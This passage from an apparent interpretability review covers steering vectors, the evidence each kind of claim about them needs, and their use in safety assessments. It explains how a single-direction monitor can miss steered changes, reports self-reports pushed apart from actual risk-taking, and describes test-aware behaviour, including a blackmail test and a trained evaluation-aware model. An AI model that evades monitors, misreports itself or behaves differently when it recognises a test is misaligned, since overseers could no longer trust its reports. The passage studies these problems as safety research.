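Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that anyone who wants the true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always identify it, and the paper gives an example in which a symmetry of the model exchanges two equally simple explanations.

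Another reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this by noting that no pretrained language model was then known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. *Parasite Features*, published over a year later, cites growing evidence that models also use more complex representations. It recommends using more flexible maps where simple ones fail, and checking carefully for false matches.

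Pluralism works well for part of the steering problem, because "adding u is sufficient" and "adding v is sufficient" can both be true. They conflict only when someone calls both u and v *the* representation of the behaviour. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the similar formal point that agreement between a network and an algorithm under all corresponding interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

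### Four claims and the evidence they need

Much of the confusion about steering vectors disappears if the wording of a claim matches the tests behind it.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Adding this vector changes the behaviour. | A larger effect than random and unrelated vectors of the same length, on new prompts and with any answer labels balanced |
| This direction is one sufficient handle on the behaviour. | The same result across strengths, types of prompt and ways of scoring, with coherent output and known side effects |
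| These vectors share a computation. | Responses that agree more than those to unrelated vectors, and circuit swaps that work in both directions but fail with an unrelated behaviour's circuit |
| The model uses this direction. | A component that varies with the behaviour in unsteered runs, and changes within its natural range that alter the behaviour |

The last two claims are independent of each other. Two vectors can act through the same computation even if the model never starts it from either direction without an intervention, and a model can use two directions in separate computations. Ablation can support the last claim, but the claim may still be true if the behaviour survives ablation, because a second copy or a backup may have taken over. None of this evidence justifies calling a direction the only one.

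The risk-taking results show how much the wording can matter. An overstated summary might read:

> We found the model's risk-taking direction, which controls how much risk it takes.

A better version would be:

In all four models, adding a direction computed from the model's own choices in one gambling task changed its choices in that task far more than adding random directions did. These directions had little effect on choices in a second gambling task or on what the models reported about themselves.

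The second version is the first kind of claim in the table. The removal tests are also some evidence for a shared computation, but they don't establish it without circuit swaps or a control for damaged answers.

### Steering in safety assessments

A monitor that tracks a trait through a single direction r can miss most of a change made along another direction. If something adds αv to the activation, where v and r are unit vectors with cosine c, the monitor's reading changes by only αc. For the misalignment adapter described earlier, the cosine was 0.04, so a push of 10 units would move the reading by 0.4. A monitor built from the changes at layer 40, where the cosine was 0.42, would detect about ten times as large a share of the push. Monitoring after the effects have merged is better, but it doesn't help if the mechanisms stay separate.

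Monitoring a model's self-reports has a similar weakness. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that moved behaviour with one that moved self-reports. When they reversed the self-report vector, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases. Someone with access to the activations could use this to make a model describe itself as cautious while it takes more risks.

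Developers also use steering to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. They suppress its representation of being tested and check whether its behaviour gets worse. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering against awareness of being tested made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

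An increase in misuse has at least two explanations. The model may have been refusing partly because it suspected a test, or the vector may weaken refusals directly. The second explanation needs to be taken seriously because of a result from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, described in Smith, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary. The team steered GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a test where it could resort to blackmail. A control vector made from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress awareness of the test.

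The book vector also affected awareness. Steering towards "top shelf" often made the model say that it was in a test, and it then didn't blackmail anyone. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail. A single unrelated contrast is therefore not a neutral baseline. A better test would compare the awareness vector's effect with the range of effects from many unrelated contrasts. The team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in how models behave when they recognise a test, but wants more evidence.

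Several nearly perpendicular awareness vectors could provide some of this evidence. If each one increased misuse in proportion to how much it reduced awareness, a direct effect on refusal would be less likely, because different vectors would need to have the same side effect in the same proportion. If misuse rose by very different amounts for the same reduction in awareness, at least some of the vectors would be affecting misuse in some way other than by reducing awareness. The comparison would be less convincing if the vectors' effects merged before they reached either awareness or refusal.

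Finding no change in behaviour is also hard to interpret, because a steering vector may leave most of the model's evaluation awareness intact. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to behave differently during evaluation, then used a steering vector to make it act as if it were deployed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a weaker result with another specially trained model, which produces a marker on 98% of benchmark questions but only 4% of ordinary chat prompts. The researchers tried one direction at 33 combinations of layers and strength and kept the most effective one that preserved accuracy, but the model still produced the marker on 76% of the benchmark questions. An assessment that used a vector like this and found no change in behaviour would mostly have tested the model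 while it still recognised the test.
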